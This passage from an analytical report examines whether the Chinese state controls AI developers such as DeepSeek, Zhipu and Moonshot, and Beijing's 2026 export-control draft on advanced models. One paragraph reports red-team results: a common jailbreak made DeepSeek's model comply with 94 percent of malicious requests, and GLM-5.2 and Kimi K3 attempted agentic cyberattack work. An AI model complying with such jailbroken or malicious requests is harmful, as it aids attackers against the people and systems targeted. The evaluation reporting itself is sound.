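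The last two allegations are weak evidence about state control, since a private company might copy a rival or get around export rules to make money. The allegation about data is more relevant because a company in China would struggle to refuse the country's security services, but their power to demand data is not evidence that they did so. On distillation, DeepSeek wrote in the material accompanying its *Nature* paper that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages it used might have contained some.

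The most serious claims are also the hardest to check. In June 2025 an unnamed senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions. That November, the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo accusing Alibaba of helping the Chinese military against American targets. The newspaper couldn't verify the accusation, and Alibaba called it false.

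In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the company. The department said Zhipu's research advanced China's military modernisation, and Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. Outsiders need the department's underlying evidence to judge whether its conclusion was right.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) renewed the case on 20 November 2026 in a joint report with the Select Committee. Its investigators reviewed documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and received classified briefings. The report has a classified annex and a public one on Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. The company documents are good evidence that American businesses use Chinese models, but they are unlikely to show who gives orders inside Zhipu or DeepSeek.

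CAISI's recent tests are stronger evidence, but they measure what the models can do, not whom their developers answer to. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged Zhipu's model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. The next month, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot's new model even better at cyberattacks, though well behind the leading American models. The House committees cite a later NIST finding that Zhipu had regained the lead among open-weight models in cyberattack capability.

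Politics may also affect when such results appear. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because Commerce Department leaders couldn't decide what to do.

The Department of Homeland Security has since ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, including other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology. The order doesn't cover national security systems, and agencies can ask for exceptions. It dates from 24 July 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). The news came on 19 October, days after DeepSeek launched a new model, as Chen (2026) noted in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*, so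 the launch can't have prompted the order. The department relied on a recommendation from a federal procurement security council and on what it called "affiliated evidence".

China's Ministry of Commerce demanded that the United States withdraw its restrictions on DeepSeek. China Daily's *China opposes US restrictions on DeepSeek* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson who accused the United States of using national security as a pretext to suppress Chinese businesses. The spokesperson said Chinese AI companies obey the laws of the countries where they operate, and threatened "all necessary measures" if the restrictions caused real harm. Governments often defend their exporters, so the ministry's support is weak evidence that it controls DeepSeek.

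### Shareholders and state capacity

State shareholding could be more concrete evidence of control. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that state investment funds and state-owned shareholders help leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses, but it is describing the developers as a group. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports a DeepSeek funding round of at least $12 billion backed by Tencent, a private company. Chinese news outlets credited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, with the decision to raise the money.

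If a state fund held part of DeepSeek, its influence would depend on the terms. A board seat or a veto would give it a say in decisions, while a small passive stake would mostly provide money and a sign of official favour. Moonshot's major investors include a state-owned investment firm, yet Colville and colleagues found DeepSeek's models the most strongly aligned with official guidance. That is only one comparison, but it does not support the idea that state money makes a model more obedient. Having no state shareholder would not prove that DeepSeek is independent either, because the CAC can shut down a chatbot without owning any of the company.

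Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has long argued against treating Chinese AI as a single project run from Beijing. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), he described ministries, private companies, university laboratories and local governments pursuing their own interests under central guidance. His newsletter, ChinAI, translates Chinese writing on AI in which many of these groups disagree. In later work he argues that foreigners overestimate China's technological power because they look at its leading inventions and neglect how slowly new technology spreads through its economy.

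Ding's account helps correct the American one, which tends to treat a state plan as proof that companies carried it out. But it has limits here, because the 2018 study came before the binding rules on chatbots, and spreading technology across a huge economy is much harder than policing a limited number of chatbot providers. The censorship studies suggest that the Chinese state polices those providers fairly well, whatever its difficulties in spreading technology.

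The state may control political answers well without having equal control over everything else a developer does. It tests political answers before a chatbot's launch, and Chinese models differ from American ones most clearly on the subjects it tests. Chinese models vary considerably in security. In 2025, a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) made DeepSeek's most secure model comply with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. CAISI found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 moderately resistant to public jailbreaks and probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. But GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tests that asked it to develop working cyberattacks as an agent, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting similar work.

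These models come from different periods, so part of the difference may be progress, and CAISI also changed some of its tests. But the content rules can't explain why Zhipu's model resisted hijacking better than its Chinese rivals. Zhipu's own engineering or customer demand for reliable agents is a more likely reason.

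## Who decides whether a model is released, 2023 to December 2026

For most of this period, no Chinese rule dealt directly with publishing a model's weights, since the chatbot filing requirement covers only services to the mainland public. Alibaba published its first Qwen weights in August 2023, the month the interim measures took effect, and DeepSeek published its first models that November.

### Why companies publish their models

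In July 2024, six months before R1 made DeepSeek famous, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet Waves why the company released its models openly. He said that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary lead, since OpenAI's secrecy hadn't stopped others from catching up. He thought a company's lasting advantage was its team. He said DeepSeek lost little by publishing its work, and that engineers were proud when others built on it, which helped with hiring. He called open source more a matter of culture than of business. He also said China should start contributing to basic innovation after years of benefiting from other countries' work, an aim the government shares.

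Graylin says DeepSeek still intends to publish its weights, and describes the company as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model. It can therefore afford to give models away more easily than a company that depends on them for revenue.

Alibaba has a more ordinary commercial reason to release its models. It sells cloud computing, and developers who build on Qwen may rent its servers. Developers have made more than 200,000 derivative models from Qwen, according to Just Security. But Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, closed. Lab leaders told Graylin that Alibaba kept models closed for business reasons, not technical or political ones. That makes sense for a company that wants its good models widely used but also wants customers to pay it directly for the best ones.

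The chip shortage gives smaller companies another reason to publish their models' weights. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that a company with few chips struggles to serve users while also training its next model. If it publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own hardware. He adds that DeepSeek's success showed start-ups how much attention, investment and talent an open release could attract.

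### State support and which came first

The government supported open source in general long before these companies published language models. Webster traces the phrase "open source and openness" to the 2017 national AI plan. Its drafters meant shared software and technical advances across many fields, since today's models didn't exist yet.

The state seems to have followed the companies in supporting open-weight models. When DeepSeek announced an early version of R1 in November 2024 and promised to publish it, The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI* (2024) called this "hardly unusual" and described Beijing's approach to AI as fairly hands-off. MERICS (2025), a German research institute on China, found in July 2025 that models and applications benefited from a favourable environment but got less direct state support than the hardware they run on. In August 2025, when Qwen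 and DeepSeek were already in use around the world, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan, which backed open-source AI communities and encouraged universities to give students credit for open-source contributions.

Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Webster warns against reading that line alone. In the second of his four views on AI, Xi called for risk awareness, security and controllability. He also asked for better measures against loss of control. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

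So the companies probably moved first, and the state adopted their success as policy. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, published in December 2025, treats state support as substantial but not the only cause, and as something that might not last. Webster also points out that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, by law or by other means, so officials evidently didn't consider any of them an unacceptable risk.

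### The talks of July 2026

That tolerance came into question in the summer of 2026. Three unnamed people told Reuters that officials had met leading technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu), over the previous month to discuss whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones (carried in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and officials from the economic planning agency attended.

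Two of the sources said the limits under discussion covered both closed and more open models. One said officials had discussed making leaks or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. The scope was unsettled and might include only future models, and the limits might never take effect. Two sources said officials were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos model, which could exploit software flaws and which Washington might use against China.

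Chinese legal experts had already outlined such limits at a roundtable in May, summarised in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. They proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools and security reviews for more advanced technology. The most sensitive frontier models would be barred from public release or kept for domestic use. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* identified signs that Beijing might adopt a tiered system.

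Yet when Graylin visited Shanghai that month, lab leaders told him they felt no government pressure to close their weights. He offered three explanations:

- The labs didn't yet know about the policy.
- Officials disagreed among themselves.
- The planned restriction was narrower than a general move to closed weights.

The first explanation is hard to accept for Alibaba and Z.ai if Reuters was right about who attended, although the people Graylin met may not have been the ones who attended. Lab leaders may also not have wanted to discuss confidential talks with a foreign visitor. The third explanation looks best in hindsight. Yang (2026) wrote in *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* on 22 July that the measures could appear in the next revision of China's export catalogue, and they did three months later, in a fairly narrow form. Internal disagreement could have produced the same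 result, because officials who wanted strict limits may have had to settle for less.

### GLM-5.3

Zhipu released its next model, GLM-5.3, between the talks and the new rules. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release on 10 September 2026, and by 22 October anyone could download the weights, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

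No published rule seems to have required Zhipu to release the model in stages, and the draft export controls didn't exist until mid-October. Zhipu might have delayed the weights to sell access first, since it has shareholders to satisfy. It might have wanted to watch for misuse while it could still withdraw the model, since its previous model's cyberattack ability had worried American testers. An official might also have asked for the delay, since Zhipu had reportedly attended the ministry's talks.

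If officials did ask for a delay, they didn't prevent publication. The case is therefore decent evidence that a leading Chinese company could still publish a strong model after the July talks, but it does little to show who set the timetable.

### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries announced their plans. The measures associated with Announcement No. 48 have two parts with different legal force.

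China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The ministries proposed adding 40 entries, 14 prohibited and 26 restricted, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest cover solar power and biomedicine. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November.

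The other part took effect at once, on 16 October. While the final catalogue is pending, exporters must register certain technology transfers before making them. A company that wants to send such technology abroad before the restrictions arrive therefore has to tell the government first.

The draft's clauses on large models use two kinds of test, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026), which cites a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. One concerns training data. Chinese data law uses "core data" for information vital to national security or the economy, and "important data" for a wider class that could do serious harm if it leaked. The draft would ban the export of models trained on core data and restrict the export of those trained on important data, whatever their size.

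The second kind of test concerns scale and ability. It applies to models with any of the following:

- training compute above 10^26 operations
- more than 2 trillion parameters
- capability in the global top ten

The post joins these with "or", so any one of them is apparently enough. They most likely define the restricted list, since the ban on models depends on core data.

The table shows how the draft would treat the main cases.

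| Case | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Foreign use through an API (a connection for other software), website or app | Outside the controls |
| Technology already public through open source or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| New open-source exports | Simplified licensing |
| Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad | Simplified licensing |
| Agents above a set performance level | Restricted |
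| Agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |
| Technology for discovering software vulnerabilities | Restricted |
| Technology for generating malicious code | Prohibited |

The cyber clauses are the part of the draft that comes closest to addressing frontier risk. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse of systems that write and modify malicious software on their own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But almost every strong coding model can find some vulnerabilities, so the clause could cover most leading models if officials read it broadly. A narrow reading would cover only specialised tools.

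The exemption for online services matters a great deal to the companies' income. Graylin found that chatbots and other text services earn little inside China, and that foreign demand for running the models had become the main source of growth. In July, officials discussed limiting foreign access, which could have cut off that income. The October draft restricts transfers but not paid access. The companies had a strong financial reason to ask for this change, but there is no direct evidence that they brought it about.

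### A model over the threshold

Kimi K3 would cross the threshold on size alone, because it has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 percent more than the limit. It probably also met the top-ten test at its release. *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE, reports that independent evaluators ranked it third among model families on several combined benchmarks, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

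Compute is harder to judge from outside. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters a model uses for each token (a word or part of one), times the number of training tokens. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in late 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold. Large models now commonly use only a small share of their parameters for each token, so a model can be far over the parameter limit and still under the compute limit. A model that used 100 billion parameters per token would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Chinese companies short of chips will probably reach the parameter limit first.

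The controls should not apply to K3 because Moonshot had already published it. If Moonshot built a successor of the same size, trained on neither core nor important data, it could sell foreigners access through its website without an export licence. It would need a licence to install the model on a foreign customer's servers. The exemption for public technology can't cover the first release of the weights, because publishing them is itself an export and they are not public until then. That is presumably why the ministry promised simplified licensing for open source. Moonshot would still choose whether to publish, but for the first time it would need the state's formal agreement.

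The top-ten test is the vaguest of the three. Whether a model makes the list depends on which benchmarks officials use and whether they count individual models or model families, since a few American companies with several versions each could fill most of the list. A model could also drop out of the top ten within months as others improved.

### The first registrations

On 22 October, six days after the duty began, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had "successfully completed the registration process and obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that foreigners could already use DeepSeek, so the approval concerned transferring and licensing the technology.

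The speed suggests that officials wanted to reassure companies and foreign customers, and the post said that AI companies could continue their commercial plans as usual. But its phrase "obtain rights" suggests that registration involves more than notifying the government. If the post describes the process accurately, registration already works somewhat like a permit, even before the ministries adopt the catalogue. The chatbot rules had also moved from registration to prior approval.

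Two quick approvals also can't show how officials would treat a harder case. DeepSeek is a national champion, and the state had good publicity reasons to name it. The post didn't mention Zhipu, whose GLM-5.3 was available for download the same day. Zhipu may have published the weights before 16 October, registered without an announcement, or had a model that the duty didn't cover.

The catalogue was still a draft on 29 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). No final version appears to have followed by early December, three weeks after comments closed.

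### How far the controls might go

On 29 October, Concordia's newsletter described the new controls as "not the end of open weight". The draft supports that view, since it does not affect models already published and promises easier licensing for new ones, and two approvals came in its first week. The newsletter did not necessarily consider open releases harmless, as on 30 September it had asked whether it was safe for China to open-source its best models.

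Catherine Thorbecke reached a similar but less reassuring conclusion in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), arguing that Beijing wasn't stopping the flow of models but was making clear that it could. Both accounts can be right, because Concordia describes how the rules would affect most releases now, while Thorbecke is concerned with the power they leave officials.

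Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance who contributed to Graylin and colleagues' conference report, sees openness as a lasting strategy. In her account, American sanctions from 2018 pushed China to develop core technologies at home while keeping its links to foreign innovation. Strong open models then reinforced that approach, which culminated in Xi's speech. She expected the government to avoid a blanket ban and to use risk tiers, testing before release and narrow prohibitions, and the October draft fits that forecast well.

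Loke's broader claim is harder to test because she defines openness to include sharing know-how and infrastructure, and says that whether future Chinese AI comes as open weights is "almost beside the point". On that definition, Beijing could stop companies from publishing their best models and still be committed to openness, as long as foreigners could rent access. That would be a large loss for developers who want to run and modify a model themselves.

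Singer and Sheehan (2025) give another reason to doubt that the present balance will last. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, they argue that Beijing tightens control when it sees China as technologically and economically strong, and loosens it in favor of growth when it sees China as behind. The softening of the chatbot rules in 2023 fits this pattern, since it came during a weak economy and soon after ChatGPT's release. So does the tightening of 2026, when Chinese models had come close to the American frontier. The draft's top-ten test applies a version of the same idea, because it would subject a model to control for being among the world's best.

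But the talks that led to the draft also reflected officials' fear of what Mythos could do to Chinese systems, and Washington had itself restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's models in June. A government that felt vulnerable might have written much the same rules. If strength is the main cause of the rules, Beijing should relax them when Chinese models fall behind again. If the main cause is fear of cyberattacks, a widening American lead would give Beijing more reason to keep them.
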